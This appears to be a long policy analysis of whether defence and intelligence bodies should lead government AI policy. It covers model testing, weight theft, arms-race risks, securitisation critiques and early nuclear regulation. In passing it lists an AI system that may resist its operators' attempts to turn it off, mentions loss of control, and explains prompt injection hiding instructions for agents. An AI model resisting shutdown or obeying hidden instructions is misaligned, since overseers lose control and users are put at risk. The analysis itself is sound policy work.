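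Governments already test models this way. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, examines Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, according to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. CAISI, the American AI institute, has worked with national laboratories on chemical and biological tests that use classified data.

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) extends the point beyond weapons recipes. Some evaluations may need law enforcement files or data that government systems collect from networks. A hostile state might also develop models by methods quite unlike those of Western companies. Testing Western products would not reveal them, so finding them would take intelligence work.

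The argument is much stronger for some weapons than for others. Nuclear design is secret almost everywhere, but a lot of dangerous biology is published in journals, and researchers have openly measured models against virologists. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some models without safeguards already beat experts on many virology benchmarks. A civilian body can also receive secret knowledge if its staff have clearances. In October 2024 President Biden made the American AI Safety Institute, which sits in the Commerce Department, a hub that could do classified work with the security agencies. Zelikow and colleagues wanted governments to give one or more institutions the lead on the most sensitive evaluations, and they praised the British and American institutes, both in civilian ministries, as a good start.

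A civilian body that needs classified information depends on security agencies to share it. An agency may withhold a dataset because it would expose a source, and the civilian body might never learn what it had missed. The agency could instead run the test itself and share only the result. But even if security agencies ran every test, they would still be evaluators, and Zelikow and colleagues say explicitly that democratic government, not evaluators, should weigh a model's risks against its benefits.

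### Companies cannot hold off foreign intelligence services alone

A model's weights, its trained parameters, are very expensive to produce but cheap to copy. Anyone who steals them can run the model elsewhere and train away its safeguards. Foreign states therefore have good reason to steal frontier models. If private companies cannot stop a determined intelligence service, their government has to help protect the models.

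The first premise is plausible. In July 2026, former officials warned the House Intelligence Committee that foreign spies were targeting American AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In a joint advisory that September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese firms of copying American models' abilities on an industrial scale through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. They wrote that the six firms had made millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

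Distillation is limited evidence for state protection, because the firms got in as customers, through shared subscriptions and intermediaries that hid who they were. Better security for the model weights would not have stopped them. AI companies have to spot and block such customers themselves, although the agencies can help by comparing what several companies have seen.

How well a company can protect its model weights from theft depends on who is trying to steal them. In 2024, researchers at RAND described five security levels for model weights. A company at level 1 can keep out amateurs. At level 3 it can withstand criminal syndicates or a disloyal employee, and at level 5 it has a plausible chance against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier companies were between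 levels 2 and 3 and that a few met parts of level 4. This is one person's guess, since companies do not publish their security levels. Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, claims that no major AI company could prevent a sophisticated state from stealing its frontier technology.

Level 5 would take years to reach. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) focuses on what companies must start early, such as special buildings and hardware. Some of its requirements copy government security because private methods may not be enough. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists what only a government can provide, including secure sites with classified protections and counterintelligence. A company cannot, for example, lawfully intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages to find out which of its engineers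 that service is trying to recruit.

Algorithmic ideas are worth stealing as well as model weights. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways such ideas could leak from companies. Many involve people more than computers. For example, an engineer can give away a valuable technique in a conversation at a conference.

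They concluded that ordinary companies could manage the first three levels of protection for ideas, but that the top two might need help from the national security community. At those top levels, staff might have to work in shielded rooms, pass government-style vetting, and accept limits on travel and on whom they talk to. Researchers with other options might well work elsewhere.

Critics can reply that the agencies may not be capable of this work. The former officials who warned Congress also testified that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Meanwhile, AI companies are recruiting from the intelligence services, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Former officers bring skill and contacts but no longer have their legal powers, so hiring them replaces only part of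 what a government can do.

State protection is more valuable when the lead it protects is larger. If open-weight models match the frontier within months, a thief saves only those months. Mahmood puts the average lag at three months, somewhat shorter than AISI's figure for cyber tasks. Even a short delay can matter a lot when defenders are using it to repair software. Some of the catching up may also depend on distillation, in which case better protection would lengthen the lag. Still, a government that pays for level 5 should have evidence that the lead is more than a few weeks.

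### Nobody owns general-purpose AI

In Australia, the medicines regulator can deal with AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator can deal with it in aircraft, but no body is responsible for the risks of a general-purpose model used for both and for thousands of other things. An article in The Strategist, by the researchers who compared AI with Britain's national risks, makes this point and argues that the national security community should take on this responsibility because handling unlikely but catastrophic events is its role.

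Defence planners spend their careers preparing for wars that may never happen, so they are used to acting on thin evidence. AI policy needs the same habit. Experts at a January 2026 meeting broadly agreed that more capable and autonomous AI could pose significant national security risks, even though its timing remained uncertain (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

RAND's Jim Mitre made the case for early planning to a Senate armed services subcommittee in March 2025. His subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed human ability across a wide range of mental tasks. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million elite programmers. His five problems, which he developed with Joel Predd, are:

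- Wonder weapons: one side suddenly gains a decisive weapon, such as a cyber attack that also destroys the victim's ability to strike back.
- Systemic shifts: AI changes the balance of power more gradually, in favour of the countries that adopt it best.
- Empowered nonexperts: a model coaches people with little training through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.
- Artificial entities: an AI system acts independently and may resist its operators' attempts to turn it off.
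- Instability: the pursuit of AGI makes states so nervous that one attacks first, perhaps because it has misjudged what a rival's AI can do.

Three of these (wonder weapons, systemic shifts and instability) are about relations between states, which defence ministries and intelligence agencies exist to understand. Help for nonexperts concerns them too, but also the police and public health officials. An AI system that escapes its operators' control may involve no enemy. Engineers at the company would be best placed to notice it, and an intelligence agency has no special insight into why a training run went wrong. Mitre offered the list as a way to judge the next US defence strategy and did not propose a lead body.

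Another weakness in the Australian argument is that a gap in responsibility is a reason to appoint somebody, but not necessarily a security body. The same researchers asked for an AI safety institute, legal duties for developers, wider infrastructure law and diplomacy to calm the race between the United States and China. Security agencies would be an odd choice to run most of that. Civilian bodies already handle some catastrophic risks. Health ministries prepare for pandemics, and civilian regulators deal with the small chance of a reactor meltdown. CSET does suggest that a security body, the Department of Homeland Security, lead preparations for AI emergencies, but for a more specific reason than general familiarity with catastrophe. The department already coordinates the agencies that oversee critical infrastructure, and an AI emergency could spread across several of those sectors.

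Security officials may not handle small chances of disaster with special care. Before the first atomic test, scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the danger below that. Hendrycks and colleagues, who describe this case, fear that officials racing a rival to build superintelligence might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of it.

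### Only top-level status brings speed, money and coordination

The remaining argument is that AI needs to become one of government's highest priorities. It is moving too fast for routine policymaking, and governments find large sums and overrule departments that disagree only for their highest priorities.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument with two historical comparisons in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. In February 2020 hardly anyone in American politics took Covid-19 seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. The government moved more slowly on the atomic bomb. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials formed a committee on uranium, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding. In 1941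 the committee ignored a British report that a bomb was coming. The full effort started that December, and the Manhattan Project eventually took 0.4% of US GDP, according to Hendrycks and colleagues.

Both stories show that governments can move fast once they are frightened, but they are weaker evidence about who should be in charge. In the pandemic, the money came through ordinary legislation, and much of it went to households and businesses. The uranium committee had the president's backing and was still slow. Supporters of security leadership could fairly point out that the committee's chairman also ran the National Bureau of Standards, the forerunner of the agency that now houses CAISI.

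Civilian bodies have also moved quickly. Britain and the United States built their AI institutes from almost nothing in a little over a year, and AISI published its first Mythos Preview results the same month Anthropic announced the model. Funding is a bigger problem than speed. IAPS wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, as do Rosen and Covino in *After Mythos*, but Anthropic offered more than that amount in free use of one model.

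Top-level attention does not reliably bring funding. Executive Order 14409 set new tasks but provided no new money. Governments can also spend large sums without putting a security body in charge. Kertai and Castro, in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, propose a one-off fund of $500 million to match what others spend on using frontier models to find and fix flaws. Congress would set it up while debating Homeland Security's budget, and the government would work alongside AI companies and infrastructure operators. The claim that only top-level status will work is therefore too strong, but an official backed by the head of government will usually find it easier to get money and make departments cooperate.

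### What the proposals would have security bodies do

| Proposal | Who would build frontier models | Main work for security bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | A state-led consortium of companies | Direct and protect the project |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Companies in several countries | Watch rival projects, deter dangerous ones, keep AI chips from terrorists |
| Rosen and Covino | US companies | Help protect models, gather intelligence and share warnings |
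| Mahmood | US companies | Test models, keep the technology from adversaries, prepare for crises |

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought the leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, perhaps under contracts like those between the Pentagon and Boeing, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the risk of theft was almost reason enough for the government to take charge. His other main reason was that no chief executive should command what might be the most powerful weapon in existence. He thought courts, legislatures and military law had a longer record of restraining power than any company board.

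As of December 2026, companies were still building the frontier models. Some of what he predicted has happened, including alarming demonstrations of hacking and growing worry in Washington, and his deadline has not passed. But he described his main claim as a forecast, and he admitted he was not confident that a government project would be competent. Supporters of such a project therefore have to show how it would be safe. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven safety features.

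Hendrycks and colleagues want security agencies heavily involved but think a US project to achieve dominance through AI would be a disaster. Satellites would easily find a giant computing site in the desert. China would have to assume that the United States was about to either dominate it or lose control of something dangerous, and would probably act before finding out which. They believe the threat of such action already restrains everyone, and call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear powers' mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, it might openly attack the data centre's power or cooling systems, and ultimately bomb the data centre itself. Governments could make the threat less dangerous by agreeing in advance which actions would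 provoke which response, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

This kind of deterrence is hard to combine with level 5 security, because it works only while states can get into each other's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues even favour understandings that nobody will fortify giant data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, states could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. The two aims are partly compatible, because Hendrycks and colleagues want weights kept from terrorists, who are much weaker than a major intelligence service. Beyond that level of security, a government would have to choose between them. In a talk summarised by NSI (2025), Mitre warned more generally that progress on one of his five problems could make another worse.

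The two 2026 proposals are more modest about who builds AI. Rosen and Covino would have the NSA help companies detect intruders, and would make the Director of National Intelligence's office the central point for information about AI risks. That office would also develop warning signs for dangerous capabilities, tied to responses agreed in advance, such as tighter export controls. Yet they would keep the main technical expertise in a civilian body, CAISI, and give it a legal basis and a wider testing remit that covers loss of control as well as misuse.

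Mahmood, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, calls the release of the newest models "national security events". He wants named agencies to lead independent testing, but he also wants faster adoption, less regulation of data centre construction and tighter controls on chips. He proposes that the government develop ways to "potentially disable" foreign projects with dangerous capabilities. This resembles the sabotage in Hendrycks and colleagues' plan. However, they expect the United States to accept that others can sabotage its projects too, while Mahmood wants to protect those projects and widen the American lead.

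An official who cites all four as support for "treating AI as a national security issue" has not yet chosen a policy. For example, funding the NSA to protect American companies would suit three of them reasonably well but could fit poorly with Hendrycks and colleagues' plan, depending on how well the protection worked.

### Contributing and leading

A security body contributes when it supplies something, such as a test result or a warning about a spy, while another body decides overall AI policy. It leads when it makes those decisions, or brokers agreement on them, and is accountable for them.

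The arguments from secret knowledge and theft are good reasons for security bodies to contribute, since companies and science ministries cannot get the same help elsewhere. But neither argument shows that an intelligence agency is especially able to decide whether a useful model is worth its risks, or what developers should have to tell the public. A government can use security bodies' help without putting them in charge of AI.

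Mythos Preview's record supports a slightly stronger case in cyber security. Cyber agencies already lead the defence of networks in many countries, and AI-assisted hacking is a faster and cheaper version of the problem they have, so it makes sense for them to lead on it, whoever is responsible for the rest. The gap between sector regulators is a reason to appoint a lead body, but gives little reason to prefer one body over another. The need for speed and money is a reason to give the lead body a standing place on the head of government's agenda, which a civilian body can also have.

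The case for security bodies leading on AI overall needs another premise, that important decisions will often require both safety evidence and intelligence. Aschenbrenner gives the clearest example. He imagines officials who have ambiguous safety results on their next model and must decide whether to delay training by three months, just as they learn that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. Nobody could make that decision well with only the safety results or only the intelligence. If such decisions became common, there would be a strong reason to bring both kinds of information together under a security council.

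Most decisions about AI have not yet required officials to act within days on intelligence they could not show to the civilian lead. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it in late July, which left time to consult academics, industry and the government. A decision that did require this would be a sign that the situation was changing.

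## The case against a security-led approach

Many people who oppose a security-led approach are as worried about AI as those who support one. They think defence and intelligence agencies would make the danger worse by treating AI as a contest with other countries or by hiding the work from people who could find mistakes in it. Other critics think the agencies would focus on the wrong systems and harms.

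### Securing the nation or securing humanity

Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, argued in *Existential Security* (2020) that national security policy could make dangers to the whole human race worse. He studied why governments so often fail to deal with such dangers. His doctoral thesis looked to history to explain these failures, and the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reprints its abstract.

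Securitisation theory holds that an issue becomes a security matter once people accept that it threatens something's survival. Sears used the theory to ask whose survival leaders had in mind. If it is the nation's, the threat is usually a rival state and the natural remedy is to be stronger than the rival, whereas if it is humanity's, the threat is the technology itself and the remedy is restraint by everyone. There is no world government to impose that restraint, so the great powers have to agree on it. Sears found that they fail to agree when they fear each other more than the shared danger. He thought the outcome depended on the stability of the distribution of power, the strength and aims of the domestic groups on each side, and what leaders believed about the threat.

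The thesis has three main cases. In the first, between 1942 and 1946, scientists and some politicians wanted to put atomic energy under international control. The plan the United States took to the United Nations in 1946 failed partly because the Americans already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not stop trying to build one until the Americans gave up theirs. In the second, between 1968 and 1972, the great powers agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned a whole class of weapon. The third, AI since 2014, was still unfolding when Sears wrote. He also looked more briefly at other cases, including the ozone hole, on which states did act together.

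Critics have applied this distinction to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 series that forecast a government-led AI project. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as national securitisation because it presents the United States, representing the "free world", as under threat from rivals such as China. The series mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. Aschenbrenner wrote that he most feared China or another adversary stealing a model just before AI began to improve itself rapidly, and he dismissed a pause in development in a few words. Critics worry that such advice helps create the race it describes, because each government sees the other preparing to win and decides it cannot risk slowing down.

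Aschenbrenner replies that a lead makes safety possible, because a country one or two years ahead could spend an extra six months making its systems safe, while a country two months ahead could not. Critics doubt that a government would ever use its lead this way. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb programme had failed, and in the late 1950s American politicians demanded more missiles to close a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

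It is unclear how much Sears's cases prove. The United States and the Soviet Union were already becoming rivals in 1946, and that rivalry could have caused both the talk of national survival and the failure to agree. Three main cases, one of them unfinished, are too few to separate the effect of the talk from the effect of the rivalry.

*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a journal article that builds on Sears, gives a somewhat different explanation of the nuclear failure. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, but President Truman was only half persuaded that it was needed, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, societies had organised themselves around the weapon and it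 was hard to remove. If that is right, early and convincing evidence of the danger would probably have helped more than a change of vocabulary.

The biological weapons case poses another problem for Sears. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the United States ended its own programme to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and that states dismantled programmes for national security reasons before they negotiated the convention. The Soviet Union, however, secretly continued its programme afterwards. Measures that governments take on AI for their own security could likewise benefit other countries. If a government makes companies guard their models against Chinese spies, the models will also be harder for terrorists to steal. If it makes developers limit what their models reveal about pathogens, other countries become safer too.

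Sears's history is good evidence that rivalry can defeat cooperation, but weaker evidence that a government adds to the rivalry whenever it calls AI a national security matter. The effect seems to depend on whether the government then focuses on the shared danger or on beating its rival.

### Where a race could lead

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country that joins the race could lose it, set off a war, or win and then lose control of what it had built. They think the idea of a race has already taken hold in the United States. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, and in September 2026 President Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But they do not think China is set on racing to superintelligence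 yet, so American haste could turn China into the competitor that Americans fear.

Governments could go to war because they misjudge each other's AI capabilities. These can't be counted by satellite as missiles can, and tests of them are imprecise, so two governments could each expect to win a fight. A government might prefer to act first if it thought its rival was about to gain a decisive lead. Such misjudgements would be especially dangerous during a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

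Rendall and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over apparently harmless research. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that racing will intensify as smaller wars spread military AI, but calls the added chance of a great-power war "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest".

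According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a technology with many uses rather than a particular weapon. They do accept that a broader technology race could include an arms race in military AI. Officials who use the term for both may end up treating civilian advances, such as a better translation app, as military threats.

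### Predictions that help to bring security control about

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposed a plan for states to deter each other's AI projects. A week later, the policy writer Anton Leicht objected in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that too many people were treating a leading role for security agencies as inevitable.

He saw little sign of it. Defence contracts for AI were tiny, and the Pentagon did not seem to be hiring leading researchers or buying chips on a huge scale. Trump had presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing power for OpenAI, almost entirely as a civilian project. The Chinese government seemed to treat its AI companies more like carmakers than arms contractors.

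Leicht thought some of the people making the prediction stood to gain from it. Established AI companies could use close ties with government to keep out newcomers, and defence technology firms could win contracts. Safety advocates might hope that Republicans who would never regulate a consumer product would agree to make a strategic asset safer. Others then rewrite their proposals in security terms so as not to miss out. Officials end up with many plans for securitising AI but little analysis of whether they should.

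Much of Leicht's evidence is now out of date. In 2026 Trump told the armed forces to adopt the most advanced models "without delay" and gave the NSA and his intelligence chief leading roles in AI policy, and his administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model. But private companies still pay for and build the frontier models, and the British and American AI institutes remain in civilian ministries. Leicht described a spectrum that runs from the Manhattan Project, through energy production, to the internet. American AI has probably moved from near the internet end to somewhere around energy production.

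Predictions were probably not the main cause. Trump signed the two documents in June, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Leicht had allowed that an external shock could overcome the political and commercial obstacles. But earlier discussion may have influenced how officials responded to the shock, and some had acted before it. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, more than a year before Mythos Preview.

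### Weaker safety standards

Researchers at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue that talk of an AI arms race is eroding safety standards that date from the nuclear arms race. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Even in the middle of the Cold War, Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life. He also held that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and leave society to decide how much of it to accept.

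Governments have agreed no such limit for AI, but Starr's bound gives an idea of how strict one might be. A 10% chance over five years of an event that kills one in every hundred people equals 200 expected deaths a year per million people, twice what Starr would have allowed.

Khlaaf and West think AI companies have filled the gap with looser versions of established methods. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific setting. Engineers can tie it to numerical limits on failure. In one common grading scheme, top-grade equipment may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and bottom-grade equipment up to once in ten. AI companies have used the same term for arguments that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what chance of failure they would accept. An official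 who knows the engineering meaning could approve an AI system just because it has something called a safety case.

Supporters of security leadership can use much of this argument for their own side. The US military has its own standard for system safety, and a defence ministry that applied it strictly to AI would be doing what Khlaaf and West ask. Khlaaf and West object to haste and to letting companies define safety, and they can cite the order to adopt models "without delay" as a recent example of haste.

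They also argue that tests of a model's general abilities are a poor guide to whether it is safe for a given job. That is right about a system that picks targets, but the tests that revealed Mythos Preview's hacking ability showed what an attacker could do with it. A government needs to know both whether a model is safe for its job and how an attacker could use it, and it should worry if its officials offer one answer in place of the other.

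### The "LLM Mirage"

American security policy has often used computing power to identify dangerous AI. President Biden's 2023 order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and export controls have restricted the most powerful chips since October 2022. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that these rules wrongly assume that danger depends mainly on the computing power behind a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that runs chatbots.

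Some military AI needs very little computing power. Ukraine's armed forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on processors roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200 chip. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is meant for training software to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A threshold of 10^26 operations would cover neither the Ukrainian models nor software trained on Zhousidun. Chinese companies have also trained strong large models, such as DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules.

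Gupta and Reddie also think a threshold is easy to bargain away when nobody has defined the harm behind it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a worldwide scheme for rationing advanced chips and controlling the export of model weights. Within four months, under a new president, it announced that it would withdraw the scheme, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. That December the government approved sales of H200-class chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Neither decision required anyone to show that the risk of weapons had fallen.

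The proposed replacement is a test of effects, under which an AI system would count as weaponised if someone deliberately used it to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or if it had the immediate capability to do so, regardless of the hardware it ran on. CAISI would design the tests and run them at a secure government computing facility. If the tests showed that a cluster of mid-range chips was enough for automated hacking, for example, the Commerce Department would have to change its thresholds immediately.

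This argument is against a way of measuring danger, and it still leaves security bodies plenty to do. Gupta and Reddie would count any system that can generate exploits for unknown software flaws as a weaponised capability, whatever its developer intended. Mythos Preview would qualify, so their definition could bring more AI under security rules than the old threshold did. US officials have already moved partly in their direction by using tests of hacking ability to decide which frontier models the 2026 order covers, but the order still does not cover small targeting systems.

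The word "mirage" is also slightly too strong. Gupta and Reddie accept that computing power matters, and the most capable general-purpose models have proved well worth watching for their use in hacking. The risk is that officials will watch only those models. A minister could check by asking how much of the AI security budget goes to less capable systems.

### Harms that fall outside security

A security body asks who might attack the country, so it has less reason to ask whether an employer's software sacks people unfairly or a bank's software refuses loans because of where applicants live. When the British government renamed its AI institute in 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Yet the government lists biased decisions and job losses among the chronic risks from AI, so another part of the state has to deal with them.

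Gupta and Reddie add that many of the people most exposed live in poorer countries. Companies export AI surveillance tools, which do not need a language model, to states in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America, where authorities can use them for heavy-handed policing or to suppress dissent. Strict limits on computing power could also leave poorer countries dependent on foreign companies for AI.

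A security approach can miss the vulnerabilities of AI systems themselves. "AI security" may mean guarding a company's models from spies, or making sure that a model behaves properly when someone tries to trick it. Protecting a model from theft does not prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. Khlaaf and West quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use. They also point out that a military that connects such a model to its systems gives attackers new ways in. An agency rushing to adopt AI could create this weakness while spending heavily on protecting the developer from theft.

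Supporters can fairly reply that nobody proposes to abolish consumer regulators or labour ministries, and that a cyber agency is well placed to study attacks on AI systems. Any neglect would come from competition for money and ministers' time. The critics will have been right if civilian regulators' AI budgets and staff shrink after a security body takes over.

### Secrecy and outside researchers

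Leicht argues that once AI is a security matter, officials can dismiss an expert's criticism by saying the expert does not know what the secret systems can do. Anyone who wants to join the debate properly then needs privileged access. Khlaaf and West fear a double layer of secrecy, in which companies hide how they build a model and the armed forces hide how they use it.

In practice, secrecy means fewer people can catch mistakes. Outsiders could find HAWK's weakness before anybody relied on it because HAWK was public, but they cannot check the classified tests that define a covered frontier model. If those tests miss a dangerous ability or flag a harmless one, only insiders can notice, and they may have little incentive to say so.

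Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a published test of nuclear weapons knowledge would give away the answers. Gupta and Reddie suggest that officials publish how they built each test and the overall results, remove only narrow sensitive details, and give independent researchers and civil society a part in running the system. AISI's published results on Mythos Preview suggest that a government tester can reveal a good deal without releasing exploits. Secrecy has gone too far when outside researchers can no longer even find out which abilities the government tests for.

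### A few officials in control

Rulers have always needed many people, such as soldiers, clerks and police officers, to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. A government with very capable AI might need far fewer of them. Rendall and colleagues think leaders are likely to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. A leader who got it could use it against opponents at home as well as abroad. This danger exists even if the AI stays under control, and a perfectly obedient system would make it worse.

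Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells repeat a warning from Ole Wæver, a founder of securitisation theory, that states may exploit security claims to expand their power without justification. At the extreme, they write, a government might set up mass surveillance to stop people developing destructive technologies. A global approach has the same problem, because an authority able to stop anyone on Earth from building a dangerous model could also abuse that ability. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in the subtitle of *Existential security* whether Sears's idea would mean "safeguarding humanity or globalising power".

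Aschenbrenner replies that courts and legislatures restrain power better than company boards do. This is a reasonable objection to leaving everything to companies, but it weakens as secrecy grows, because judges and legislators can restrain only what they know about. It also offers little reassurance about countries without independent courts. How serious the danger is depends partly on the agency's role, since an agency that commands frontier models has far more power to abuse than one that tests them for a few weeks before release.

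### Which objections apply to any security role

Most of these arguments leave room for security bodies to help. The risks that workers and consumers will be neglected and that a few officials will hold control are reasons not to put one security body in sole charge of AI. The exclusion of outside researchers is an argument against secret control. Khlaaf and West, like Gupta and Reddie, focus mainly on the standards and measurements a government uses, which a civilian ministry could also get wrong.

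One of Leicht's arguments applies even to a small security role. He thinks securitisation is irreversible, because information stays privileged, contractors keep their advantage and a defence ministry resists giving up its new budget. That is probably too strong, since the US Army handed its atomic programme to a civilian commission in 1947, although most of the secrecy stayed. Still, a cautious government could begin by giving security agencies tasks it can take back, such as testing under an agreement with an end date.

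The argument about racing can also apply when a security body has only a small role, if that role is to help beat a rival. But civilian bodies can race too. The Commerce Department runs the American chip controls, and a science ministry can heavily fund a national champion. Moving AI out of the intelligence agencies would therefore not stop a race. To stop one, each side needs some reason to believe that the other is holding back.

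### Treating AI as a shared international risk

The main alternative is for governments to treat the most dangerous AI as a shared problem and seek limits that each can check the others are keeping. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to put safety first, both on its own and with other countries. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, calls for repairing relations between the great powers and moving towards "common security". He is writing about nuclear weapons, but his reasoning also applies to AI. A policy that fails to protect humanity also fails the nation, because a nation cannot survive a catastrophe that destroys civilisation.

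After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel is modest, but it directly addresses the danger of misjudgement. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by accident, Washington could explain before Beijing assumed an attack. The channel's usefulness will depend on whether each side reports incidents even when they are embarrassing.

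Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

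Six governments, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The two most important countries, the United States and China, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

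Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A year is short for a treaty but not unreasonably so, since governments drafted and debated the 1946 plan for atomic energy in about that time, although that plan failed.

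As of early December 2026, none of these efforts has produced a common limit on what anyone may build, so a government cannot yet rely on them in place of its own precautions. Verification may be the hardest part. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits arms control with reducing past catastrophic risks, but finds both the diplomacy and the technical means of checking compliance unprepared for military AI. A stolen or hidden model fits on a few computer drives, which makes it harder for inspectors to find than a missile silo. Intelligence agencies would therefore have to do much of the work of detecting cheating.

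## What past security reviews of new technologies achieved

Governments have reviewed new technologies for security dangers since the 1940s, and some of those reviews left detailed records. Six examples are useful for AI: civilian nuclear power, cryptography, US export controls on new technologies, the screening of foreign investment, US oversight of risky virus research, and two technology strategy offices that Britain and Australia set up to work closely with their prime ministers. For each, an official deciding about AI would want to know who made the assessments, what powers they had, how many cases they handled and how fast, what they caught and missed, and what changed afterwards.

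Failures are easier to find in the records than successes. An accident or a leaked document shows that reviewers missed something, but when a foreign buyer expects a refusal and so never makes an offer, there is no record of it. A low number of refusals is therefore weak evidence that a review did nothing.

### Nuclear power: promoter and regulator in one

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian body, took over the Army's bomb programme in 1947. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build nuclear power stations and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to regulate its safety. The AEC also kept making nuclear weapons.

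Nobody could build or run a reactor without a licence from the AEC, which could also inspect plants and set conditions. It sometimes used these powers well. In 1964 its staff concluded that a site at Bodega Bay in California, close to the San Andreas fault, was unsuitable for a reactor, and the utility gave up the project.

Then reactor orders surged. According to historians of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC's successor as regulator, licensing and inspection work grew by about 600% between 1965 and 1970, while the regulatory staff grew by about 50%. This left nearly five times as much work per person. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months.

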